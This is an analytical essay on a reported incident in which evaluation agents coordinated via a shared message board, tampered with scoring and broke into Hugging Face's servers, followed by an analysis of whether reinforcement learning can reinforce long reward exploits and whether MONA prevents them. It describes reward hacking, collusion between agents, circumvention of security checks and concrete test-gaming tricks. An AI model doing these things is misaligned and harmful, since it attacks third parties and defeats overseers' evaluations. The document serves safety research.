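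Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. The two fullest accounts followed on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI with more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual runs. OpenAI set the dates they could cover and could remove non-public information. There was too much material for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

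### A test with unsolvable tasks

The benchmark, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known vulnerability. The agent has to use that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. According to the instructions, any other method would fail.

Some of the tasks can't be solved this way. OpenAI reports that no model has produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Wijk and colleagues give the benchmark authors' estimate that 30 to 40 per cent are impossible. Both figures could be right, since OpenAI's scoring didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, and some impossible tasks may count as solved because a model cheated. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

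OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, and some discovered they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

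### From a request for help to a break-in

Late on 8 July, an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a message asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the message board. They had also worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, which gave them the answer to any task without breaking into anything. Greenblatt (2026) says they did this within four hours.

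The agents thought they couldn't use the flag. They had read the benchmark's published paper and believed that the scorer would check the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get past this check. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had not implemented the check, so an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flag.

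The agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, alter the records of their own runs, and tamper with the scoring. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On the morning of 9 July, the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing another model's attempts at a similar benchmark, and asked whether anyone could get access. The next morning, another agent found working credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal private data, and that afternoon a third agent ran its own commands on the company's servers.

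By early 12 July, the agents had administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. At about 01:30 that day, many of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Its own reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over five days.

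### Which stages could pay by themselves

Nearly every stage was worthless unless something later succeeded.

| Stage | Purpose | What still had to happen before it could earn reward |
|---|---|---|
| Using the message board | Get help with a task | Another agent had to supply something useful |
| Working out the flags | Have an answer to submit | Only submission, although the agents believed otherwise |
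| Reaching the internet | Find outside information | The agents had to find something that helped |
| Obtaining Hugging Face credentials | Reach restricted data | The data had to contain something useful |
| Breaking into Hugging Face | Learn how the scorer worked | The agents had to find that information, build a cheat from it and submit |
| Planting an easier target program | Make an impossible task possible | The test had to load the replacement, and the agent had to solve it |

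The stages of the attack depended on each other, as the removal test requires. Without the credentials and the first leak of private data, the agents would have had much less to work with in the later stages. But the attack as a whole fails the test, which makes it an attempted multi-step exploit rather than a completed one. By 13 July, the agents hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer, so as far as we know, removing the attack wouldn't have reduced their reward.

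A much shorter exploit would have worked, since an agent needed only to calculate the flag and submit it. The agents took a longer route only because they wrongly believed that the short one was blocked. The agents in Rogero's report similarly escalate when a route is closed.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand the scorer, and only secondarily to steal answers. Part of their evidence comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. GPT-5.6 Sol read these agents' records and listed the reasons each one gave. It found that 97 gave an interest in the scorer as a reason, and 89 gave an interest in solutions or other agents' attempts. Asked to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or attempts for about 30 per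 cent.

These percentages are weak evidence. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully, and they found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The two motives also overlap, because the record of an earlier attempt might both contain a solution and show how the scorer worked.

OpenAI describes the motive differently, saying the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Fortune (2026) had given a similar explanation in July but also quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent was mapping out what it could do.

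The agents' situation supports Wijk and colleagues better than the percentages do. Many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution, and they had a way to calculate the flag. They thought they lacked a way to make the flag look properly earned, and a stolen answer wouldn't have given them one.

The length of the intended exploit depends on the agents' motive. An agent can just copy a stolen answer, as o3 did in Thaman's log task, but an agent with information about a scorer must use it to design a cheat, carry it out and submit the result before earning any reward.

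### A plan or a series of openings

The attack doesn't appear to have been planned from the start. It began with a question about one dataset, and most agents joined only after another agent had shown that a break-in was possible. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. One agent dropped a different project as soon as it saw the news.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and then became a coordinator, hoped to find records of earlier attempts at its task, reasoning that even failed attempts might contain new ideas. Another leading agent hoped Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the target programs. It sent other agents to look and seemed to lose interest when they found no connection. The agents also handled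 security checks in what the investigators call a "fairly myopic" way, getting around whatever blocked their next move.

The attempt to replace the target programs took more foresight. The agents built easier versions and placed them where the testing system might fetch them. They then looked for a way to force a restart that would load the replacements, after which an agent could solve its task in the approved way. Building an easier program makes sense only as preparation for the later steps, so these agents were following a plan several steps long. OpenAI confirmed that the agents had planted a replacement but found no evidence that any test had run it.

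### Can shared messages replace foresight?

One street cleaner could empty the bins to get the returnable bottles and leave a note of where the litter is. A second cleaner could then read the note and sweep up for pay. Together they would have carried out the exploit from the beginning of this report, although neither planned it.

In much of the attack on Hugging Face, each agent only had to see that the latest discovery made another step possible. One agent was trying to get a dataset, another found credentials, and others used what those two had posted. These discoveries stayed on the board after the agents that made them had stopped. About ten hours after the board began, the agent that had started it passed its own notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues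 picked at random had at some point received work that originated with this newer agent.

The board also let agents learn about the scorer, which none could have done alone. An agent stops running once it submits its work, so it never sees what the scorer does. Some agents therefore left behind small programs, which they called trip-wires, to report to the board when scoring began. After many failures, one agent, with help from perhaps a dozen others, received the beginning of the command that starts the scorer.

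Planning further ahead within its own episode would not give an agent a reason to set a trip-wire, because the information arrives after the episode has ended and can help only others. A fault in the trip-wire could also make the agent fail its task. Some agents wrote that they wanted to help their peers. Others thought they had nothing to lose, because they had already seen their flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them. The agent that first proposed trip-wires deleted its own, more ambitious version minutes before submitting, after estimating that it would be useful in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and carried a risk of perhaps 20 per cent.

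Messages can also spread mistakes. The founder told its successor that the scorer was strict, and agents warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flags. An agent that had never seen the board but worked out its flag and submitted it would have done better than many that followed this advice. In a simpler coordination failure, one agent announced a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none replied.

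Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several results that even a very long-running single agent probably couldn't have reached. They couldn't test this on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. The comparison would in any case be weak evidence about short-sighted agents, because OpenAI had trained this model to persist and some agents had budgets for several days of work. The incident shows that agents can use messages to continue a chain of steps after one of them stops, but it doesn't show that a group of agents with little foresight could have built the same chain.

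### More time, and what training had rewarded

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) appeared on 20 July, the day the company found evidence linking its agents to the attack. It describes failures during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI says that persistence gives such models more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that tests intended for shorter-horizon models may miss those actions. The company paused access to the model, built new tests and added monitoring that covers whole runs, then restored limited access.

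This argument concerns how long a model can work alone and doesn't require it to plan further ahead. The ExploitGym data fit the argument. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the message board. These agents had more time to find the board, but they may also have planned better, and the published rates don't separate the two explanations.

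The incident happened during an evaluation, which measures a model without adjusting it, so it can't show whether training had rewarded a sequence like this one. Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover the behaviour's origins in training. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

OpenAI's review found that training had rewarded some components of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. In training runs that contributed to the main model, attempts to probe systems outside the task and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents became more common. OpenAI reports no case in which training rewarded the whole sequence, from asking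 other agents for help to attacking another company for clues about a scorer.

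## Whether training can discover and reinforce long exploits

Training can teach a whole sequence like the one in the July attack only if the model carries it out at least once and the reward then makes it more likely to happen again. A long exploit is hard to discover because every step must happen in the same episode. It is also hard to reinforce because one reward at the end is spread across many actions, most of which may not have contributed to earning it.

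### How often a complete exploit turns up

Suppose that an exploit needs five steps, that the model tries each of them in a tenth of its episodes, independently of the others, and that nothing pays until all five are in place. The chance of completing it in any one episode is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or once in 100,000 episodes. If each step earned a reward of its own, the model could learn them in turn. It would need about ten tries to come across each one, or 50 in all, assuming that it learns a step from a single success. The slanted loan summaries in the Gemini experiment were of this easier kind, since they earned extra reward before the model had learned to decode them.

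Language models don't usually choose their steps independently, though. A model that has read a lot about software testing may think of a complete plan for defeating the tests. If it proposes and carries out the full plan in 1 per cent of episodes, it needs about 100 episodes to succeed, whether the plan has two steps or ten. The difficulty of discovering an exploit therefore depends on how many steps the model has to find separately.

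A single success won't make the exploit common either. Suppose that each success makes the model one and a half times as likely to repeat the exploit. The first success takes 100,000 episodes on average, the second another 67,000 and the third another 44,000. The exploit becomes common after roughly 300,000 episodes, and most of that time is spent waiting for the first few successes. The model that starts at 1 per cent needs only about 300 episodes.

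A large training run can reach these numbers. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on coding, terminal and office tasks, using 256 episodes per model update. At that rate, 100,000 episodes would take about 390 updates. But each further step that the model tries only a tenth of the time multiplies the number of updates needed by ten, so a seven-step exploit would need about 39,000.

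Models in the same study were slow to discover solutions of any kind. A screening model failed all eight attempts on 2,559 of the study's 3,096 feature-building tasks. When the researchers then sampled tasks evenly for 25 training steps, the model in training solved 33 of those 2,559 at least once.

### Delayed rewards and all-or-nothing rewards

A long wait for a reward doesn't always make learning difficult. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tried to find out what does. They started from a deliberately simple learning method. To choose its first action, the method tries every possible sequence of k actions, follows each with m episodes of random play, and averages the total reward. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average, then repeats the process for each later action in the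 episode.

If there are A possible actions and the episode lasts T steps, this takes

T² × Aᵏ × m

steps of experience. Writing m as a power of A turns the expression into T² × Aᴴ, where

H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the smallest H for which the method finds the best policy at least half the time. It measures how much search a problem requires, which can be far less than the episode's length suggests.

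If an agent makes ten choices between two actions and only one of the 1,024 possible sequences earns a reward, random play after a correct first choice earns it once in 512 tries on average. After a wrong first choice, it never does. The method needs hundreds of episodes to tell the two first choices apart, and each additional choice doubles that number. If every correct choice instead adds a point, but the agent receives all its points at the end, a correct first choice leads to 5.5 points on average and a wrong one to 4.5. A few dozen episodes then reveal the difference, even though the reward comes just as late. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same comparison in general form and find that the effective horizon is about as long as the episode when only one sequence earns a reward, but short when good choices add up, even if the agent receives the total only at the end.

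They then worked out every possible position in 155 small versions of standard test environments, including Atari games and gridworlds, and trained agents on them with PPO, which adjusts a neural network by trial and error. In 104 environments, an agent could play perfectly by choosing whichever action would turn out best if it played at random afterwards. PPO found the best policy in 80 of these (77 per cent), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29 per cent). The effective horizon also predicted how long PPO needed, with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.24 for a worst-case estimate based on the full length of the episode. In a 50-step version of the Atari game Freeway, PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million steps of experience, while the worst-case estimate was more than 10²⁵.

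Whether training can find a long exploit therefore depends largely on whether completing part of it tends to earn more reward than doing none of it. The exploit attempted on the Kubernetes task in *SWE-Marathon* was hard to find in this way, because emptying the real tests earned nothing unless the agent also added dummy ones.

These environments were deterministic and at most 200 steps long, and the effective horizon doesn't account for an agent's ability to apply what it learned in one situation to another, which language models do constantly. But Laidlaw and colleagues also tested agents that started from an already trained policy, and the effective horizon still predicted how much faster or slower they would learn. Random play is the wrong comparison for a language model, because the value of a first step depends on what the model usually does next. If a model that has just emptied a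 test file usually goes on to add dummy tests, emptying the file soon turns out to be useful, but if it usually repairs the file, emptying it looks useless however many times the model tries it.

OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, learned over much longer episodes, with about 20,000 moves in a match. OpenAI rewarded it for events during the match, such as earning gold and killing opponents, as well as for winning. These intermediate rewards make the game more like the problem in which good choices add up. So although OpenAI Five is good evidence that training can cope with very long episodes, it is weak evidence that training could find an exploit whose preparation earns no reward.

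### What one success teaches

Once a model has completed an exploit, the training method determines how strongly to reinforce it. Most methods used on language models are forms of policy gradient. They change the model's parameters in the direction

sum over all actions of: A × ∇ log π(action | situation)

Here π is the probability the model gives the action, and ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that raises that probability fastest. A, the advantage, sets the size of the change, and a negative advantage makes the action less likely. In the simplest version, A is the total reward for the episode.

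Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, runs the same task several times and compares the results:

A = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Every action in an attempt receives the same A. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, gives a version that omits dividing by the standard deviation, and developers use both versions. With the division, if one attempt in 16 succeeds and earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. Every action in the successful attempt then receives (1 − 0.0625) ÷ 0.242, or +3.87, including both the command that defeated the tests and unnecessary actions such as listing the same folder again.

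The next table extends this to other success rates and assumes that one of the successes is an exploit.

| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Exploit's lead over the average honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | 4.13 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 1.85 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.07 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one exploit and seven honest attempts succeed, the exploit gains no more than each honest success. Exploiting still does better than honest work on average, because each of the eight honest failures loses as much as each success gains. The gap shrinks as honest attempts become more reliable and disappears when all of them succeed. An all-or-nothing reward therefore favours exploits mainly on tasks where honest work fails.

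None of these calculations depend on the number of steps in the exploit. If the only success in a group is a 40-step exploit, its first preparatory step receives +3.87, the same as its last. There is no discount, so the optimization horizon covers the entire episode. However, any useless steps in the episode also receive +3.87. Over many episodes, an action that is equally common in successes and failures gains nothing on average, but if the model rarely succeeds, training has few chances to distinguish useful steps from useless ones.

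*Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes two resulting errors. Training reinforces redundant actions in successful episodes and discourages useful ones in failed episodes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found a case of the first error. In one office task, a language model grading the work gave full marks to an episode in which the software had rejected 90 badly formed tool calls over 144 turns. Two training steps later, badly formed calls appeared in every episode used for training on office tasks, and in 94 per cent of turns. The researchers blame the lenient grading. Uniform credit probably contributed, since it rewarded the badly formed calls as much as the working ones.

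Other parts of a training set-up can favour short exploits over long ones. On coding and terminal tasks, Zhang and colleagues cut the reward by 20 per cent if an agent ran out of time or turns. Once four fifths of the attempts in a group had finished, they also stopped any that had lasted 40 minutes. Both rules would disadvantage an exploit that takes longer than honest work, as blocking the camera does.

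Their method of choosing tasks could instead help a rare exploit spread. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so they limited attempts on unsolved tasks and concentrated on those the model sometimes solved. A task with one success in eight attempts gets 88 per cent of the maximum weight, and one with eight gets about 1 per cent. The weight depends only on how often the model earned the reward. If its first success on a task came from an exploit, the task would come up more often, giving the model more chances to repeat the exploit.

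### Credit for single turns

Researchers have proposed many ways of giving different credit to different turns, and Zhang's survey explains why. In one set-up, coding agents used about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, and a single wrong tool call at turn 3 could cause dozens of correct actions after it to receive the same penalty. The survey first estimates that the learning signal for each action is about 100 times weaker over 100 turns than over one. It later makes the safer claim that no general rule links the strength of the signal to length alone.

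The results in *MACO-RL* also count against the more pessimistic estimate. Its agents could take up to 150 steps on coding tasks, and every action in an episode received the same advantage. Even so, training raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, from 70.2 to 79.0 per cent on a standard software-repair benchmark. The older Qwen3.5-27B gained only 1.2 points, which could be chance. Giving every action the same credit can evidently work over long episodes, though not reliably.

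*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced an influential alternative called GiGPO. It finds situations that occur in several attempts at the same task and compares what happened after each action taken there. If an agent reaches the same kitchen in three attempts and succeeds only in the one where it opens the fridge, opening the fridge gets extra credit.

Most of these papers use two test environments: ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) gives limits of 50 turns for ALFWorld and 15 for WebShop. It uses GiGPO's setup, in which the agent sees only its two most recent steps. Training can reward preparation made 40 turns earlier, but the agent won't remember making it. A long exploit could therefore work only if the preparation visibly changed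 the environment, as putting a box in front of a camera does.

*Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the best comparison of methods, because it uses each of them to train the same small model. The model solved 75.8 per cent of ALFWorld tasks when trained with GRPO, 85.5 per cent with GiGPO, and 90.1 per cent with ProGPO, the paper's own method. The gains can be much smaller on harder problems. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports improvements over GRPO of up to 22 per cent on WebShop and 14 per cent on ALFWorld. But when agents had to use the programming interfaces of several apps, its new method scored 27.6 and 21.7 on two measures, against 24.8 and 20.7 for GRPO. GiGPO did slightly better than GRPO on one measure and worse on the other.

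*How Much, Then Where* (2026) examines whether assigning credit more finely matters more in longer episodes. It compares a method that spreads credit evenly over an episode with one that estimates how much credit each action should get. We added the share of failures that the second method removed to the table, because the first method already solved nearly all the short episodes, leaving little room for improvement on them.

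| Actions in the episode | Success with even credit | Success with credit per action | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 94.2% | 94.6% | 7% |
| 6 to 10 | 92.1% | 93.5% | 18% |
| 11 to 20 | 88.4% | 91.8% | 29% |
| 21 or more | 82.6% | 88.2% | 32% |

The benefit grows with length even after this adjustment. But the figures come from a single training run of each method, and an agent that gets lost takes more actions, so the longest episodes are also the ones where the agent had the most trouble. The paper also cites the larger benefit on WebShop than on ALFWorld as support, but WebShop has shorter episodes under the usual step limits.

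Several newer methods use other evidence to evaluate each turn. *TRACE* (2026) assigns credit to each tool call according to how it changes the information available to the agent. *SWE-MILE* (2026) uses milestones on the way to a finished software patch. *VETTA* (2026) trains a small additional network to estimate the value of each turn and each token within it. *AgentOPSD* (2026) compares the probabilities the agent assigns to its actions with those assigned by a teacher that has extra information.

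A higher success rate doesn't prove that any of these methods gave credit to the right turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) points out that researchers still judge the methods mainly by whether the whole task succeeded. Zhang's survey describes a stricter check, which is to restore the environment to its exact state before an action, try a different action, and compare the results. This is essentially the removal test. It takes a lot of resources and may be impossible on live websites or other people's servers.

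### How finer credit treats preparation

Finer-grained credit should help training reinforce a long exploit, because a preparatory step that makes the final reward more likely earns credit just as an honest step does. The amount depends on the formula. Zhang describes SPA-RL, which credits each turn with the increase in an estimated progress score, and IGPO, which uses the increase in the logarithm of the chance of success. We can apply both to the five-step exploit, using the chance of success as SPA-RL's progress score. The model tries each remaining step a tenth of the time, so each completed step makes success ten times as likely.

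| Step completed | Chance of success afterwards | Credit from the increase | Credit from the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 2.3 |
| Second | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 2.3 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.009 | 2.3 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.09 | 2.3 |
| Fifth | 1 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The first formula gives 90 per cent of the credit to the last step and almost none to the early preparation. As the model gets better at the last step, the fourth step becomes more valuable, and the model learns the exploit backwards from the end, much as values spread back through the table in Camera Dropbox. The second formula credits all five steps equally from the start of training.

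Both formulas need an estimate of the chance of success, which experience can't provide until the exploit has succeeded at least a few times. GiGPO has a similar limitation. It can compare the first unusual action with what other attempts did in the same situation, but if only one attempt takes that action, GiGPO has nothing to compare its later steps with. These methods therefore make it easier to reinforce an exploit that the model already performs occasionally, but do much less to help it find one.

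If a separate model scores each turn, the effect depends on which actions that model scores highly. It might give a low score to an agent that empties a test file. But scoring single turns also creates new, short exploits. The survey cites work on mathematical reasoning arguing that a model can collect points for safe-looking steps that contribute nothing to a correct answer. The proposed remedy is to value a position by the lowest score among the steps still to come, instead of by the sum of all the scores.

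### Training on tasks with known loopholes

EleutherAI's difficulties show that a reward alone may not be enough for a model to learn an exploit. Its 26 exploits ranged from inserting a particular string as a comment to altering the inputs from which the test program later calculated the expected answers. Although every task description contained a hint, the measure of reward hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward in the training run that EleutherAI published as an example. Some of the rise in measured hacking was spurious, because weak tests had accepted honest attempts that contained mistakes.

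Models learned exploits in training much more readily when researchers told them about the exploits first. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) showed that RL on coding tasks can bring out exploits that a model already knows. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) used the same three exploits with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The first exploit ends the test program early with a success signal. The second returns an object that registers as equal to whatever the test compares it with. The third adds a configuration file that changes failed results to passes.

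In one version of the experiment, the instructions described all three exploits. In the other, the models read synthetic documents about the testing software before RL began, and the instructions didn't mention exploits. All four models learned to use the exploits in both versions within 500 training steps. Instructions that prohibited the exploits delayed and reduced their use but didn't prevent it.

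These results fit the calculations for both discovery and reinforcement. The models already had information about the exploits, so little discovery was needed. The researchers had also selected difficult programming problems, and when the instructions described the exploits, the share of programs that passed a strict test stayed near zero throughout. An exploit would therefore often have been the only success in its group, and GRPO reinforces an exploit most in that case.

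Each of the three exploits fits into a single submission. The configuration file is separate from the solution, but the model writes both in the same response and gets no feedback in between. If we count each response as one step, these are single-step exploits. The experiment shows how training can turn knowledge of a loophole into a habit of using it, but it doesn't test whether training can teach a model to build an exploit over many turns.

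Agents can also learn an exploit from each other's code without any training. Hu and colleagues showed other models example programs that one of the trained models had written for different tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 used one of the exploits in 51.5 per cent of its own submissions after three examples and in 84.9 per cent after ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1 per cent. If a training set-up lets agents read each other's work, one agent's discovery could spare the others a long search.

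The agents in *MACO-RL* found their exploit on ordinary tasks that involved building features in existing software. The reward was 1 only if every required test passed. In an early run, agents copied an existing solution in 12.33 per cent of all episodes on these tasks and in 42.84 per cent of the episodes that earned a reward, so at most 29 per cent of episodes earned a reward, and fewer than 17 per cent earned one without copying. Attempts without copying usually failed, so copying would have received a large advantage.

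The copied code came from places the researchers had overlooked, such as old build folders, stored software packages and a second source directory. In one case, an agent used the project's version history to look up the official fix. The agent needs a few actions to find the copy, move it into place, and sometimes repair the links to other files. Like o3's shortcut in Thaman's log task, this exploit passes the removal test only because the agent has to find the solution before using it. It is also much shorter than writing the feature. The paper gives one overall rate for the run, so we can't tell whether training made copying more common or the model copied as often at the start.

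| Study | Exploit | What it requires | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 26 kinds, such as adding a certain comment or altering test inputs | Usually one submission | Hints in the task, and in some runs a request to look for exploits |
| Hu and colleagues | Ending the tests early, returning an object equal to everything, or rewriting the results | One submission | Instructions or earlier training documents |
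| Zhang and colleagues | Copying an existing solution | Finding the copy, moving it and sometimes repairing it | Files left in the environment |

In all three studies, the model could complete the exploit without a long series of steps that earned no reward on their own. The studies support the claim that RL reinforces short exploits that a model knows of or can easily find, but none includes an example of RL building up a long one.

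### Whether short exploits lead to longer ones

Training may not need to reward a long exploit directly. If rewards for short exploits teach a model to look for weaknesses in its tests, it might later put together a longer exploit that it never performed in training.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of increasingly serious exploits, beginning with flattery of a user's political views, and then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward. The model had never been trained to edit this code, but it did so in a small fraction of trials, well under 1 per cent. This is evidence that a model trained on milder reward exploits can go on to attempt more serious ones. However, the exploits in the series increased more in seriousness than in length, and editing the reward took only a few actions.

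EleutherAI's later experiments measured more directly how well training on some kinds of exploit transfers to others. The team trained models to imitate 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 other kinds. When asked to look for exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35 per cent of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about a quarter of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent.

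The two models learned about equally well how to find new exploits, but only one became much more inclined to use them unasked. Training mostly made models more consistent at exploits they could already find when prompted. There were a few exceptions, such as replacing the function under test with a fake, which both Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B managed only after training. However, these models learned by imitation, so the results don't show that RL would have the same effect. The new exploits also differed from the old ones in kind and weren't chosen to be longer.

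Even a modest increase in a model's general tendency to exploit tasks could make long exploits much easier to discover. Suppose training on short exploits doubles the chance that a model tries each step of the five-step exploit, from 0.1 to 0.2. The chance of completing all five steps rises by a factor of 2⁵, or 32, and the average wait for the first success falls from 100,000 episodes to 3,125. If the chance of each step rises to 0.5, the wait falls to 32 episodes. The large gap in exploit rates between DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero suggests that training can change this general tendency by at least this much, although the two models also differ in ways other than their use of RL.

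OpenAI found that training had rewarded some components of the July attack, which is consistent with this possibility. An agent that has learned several such components separately doesn't have to rediscover them when a task calls for all of them. It still has to combine them in the right order, and nobody has measured how much of that ability comes from rewarded exploits and how much from general planning skill.

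To test directly whether models plan long exploits as a whole, researchers could train them only on single-step exploits, then give them tasks whose only loophole needs two, three or four steps, each worthless without the others. If the training had merely made each step more likely, the success rate should fall by about the same factor with every added step. For example, a model that tries each step half the time would complete a two-step exploit in 25 per cent of episodes and a four-step one in about 6 per cent. If the rate fell much more slowly, the model would probably be planning the exploit as a whole.

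## Whether short-horizon training keeps these exploits out of reach

Training can reinforce the first step of a long exploit only if it credits that step with a reward that comes later. MONA does not pass later rewards back to earlier steps. It trains each action only on that action's own reward and relies on an overseer to judge the action's future value.

### What MONA optimizes

In each situation, ordinary RL looks for the action that maximizes

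reward for this action + expected total of all later rewards

MONA looks for the action that maximizes

reward for this action + approval

In both ordinary RL and MONA, the second term measures how useful the action will be later. Ordinary RL gets this from what happened later in recorded episodes, while MONA gets it from an overseer, who must judge the action without seeing its outcome. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using human ratings, hand-written rules, a model trained to predict ratings, or even a research project that lasts far longer than the agent's task. The agent may also explain its action before the overseer judges it, although this makes it easier to win approval for a bad one.

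Rewarding each step separately does not keep these exploits out of reach if training still optimizes the sum of the rewards. The ordinary agents in the two Gemini experiments were trained this way and still learned the exploits. Lindner told Filan that "process supervision" once meant roughly what MONA does, but that people now use the term for this kind of training.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would collect. If the approval equals the future reward that some expert would collect, they prove that the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. This is because the agent always picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards, and the expert's own choice is always among the options.

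Both results measure success by the reward function, which may be faulty. In the illustrative position from Camera Dropbox, honest play returned 0.94 over the episode and the exploit returned 1.82. If the overseer forecast this faulty reward perfectly, the first move towards the exploit would score −0.01 + 1.83 = 1.82, and the first move of the honest route would score −0.01 + 0.95 = 0.94. An agent that optimized only this one step would block the camera. A short horizon therefore protects against the exploit only if the overseer's approval reflects what people want instead of simply predicting the reward.

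### Why the agent gains nothing by steering later rewards

The main theorem uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each event to the events it affects. Some of these events are rewards that training counts. Farquhar and colleagues adopt Everitt and colleagues' earlier criterion that an agent has an incentive to control an event exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that event, to a counted reward.

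In the test-writing task, the agent's first action affects two rewards:

tests → problem with tests attached → grade for the tests

tests → problem with tests attached → code and its results → reward for the code

Ordinary RL counts both rewards when it adjusts the tests. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every event on the path to either reward, including how easily its later code will pass.

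When training adjusts the choice of tests, MONA counts only the grade. Easy tests still make the code easier to write, so the second path still exists, but the reward at the end of it no longer counts towards that choice. The agent therefore has an incentive to influence the grade and nothing after it. The same reasoning applies to an episode of any length, because no later situation or reward affects what counts when training adjusts an action.

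When training then turns to the code, the reward for passing the tests now counts, so the agent has an incentive to exploit any tests that happen to be easy. But the tests already exist by then, and the code can't change them. MONA therefore removes the incentive to set up an exploit, but not the incentive to use one that is already there.

The theorem depends on how the overseer grades the tests. If the overseer ran the agent's code before grading them, an arrow would lead from the code's results to the grade, and the agent would again gain from making it easy for its own code to pass. Even when the theorem holds, the agent has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion, for instance by writing tests that look more thorough than they are.

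Another limitation comes from using one neural network for both steps. The theorem treats each action as a separate decision, but an update that improves the code may also change how the network writes tests, even if no reward encouraged that change. This didn't produce the exploit in the experiment, but an analysis of incentives can't rule it out.

### Exploits without an incentive to prepare

A myopic agent will learn a preparatory step if that step happens to score at least as well as the alternatives. This could have happened in the loan experiment. Filan suggested that a model summarising a Welsh applicant's details might, without any purpose, write slightly differently than it would for an English applicant. MONA wouldn't reward the difference itself, but it would reward the agent for noticing it in the second step.

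The MONA agent didn't learn to do this, perhaps because cash flow already gave the right answer 70 per cent of the time. Following a single yes-or-no hint about nationality instead would have helped only if the hint was right more often than that, so a faint hint would not have increased the agent's reward. Lindner guessed that the training was too weak or the model too poor at decoding, and said that harder optimization might still produce the exploit. He also thought an exploit was more likely to arise by accident when it needs only one bit of information, as it did here, than when it needs a complicated message.

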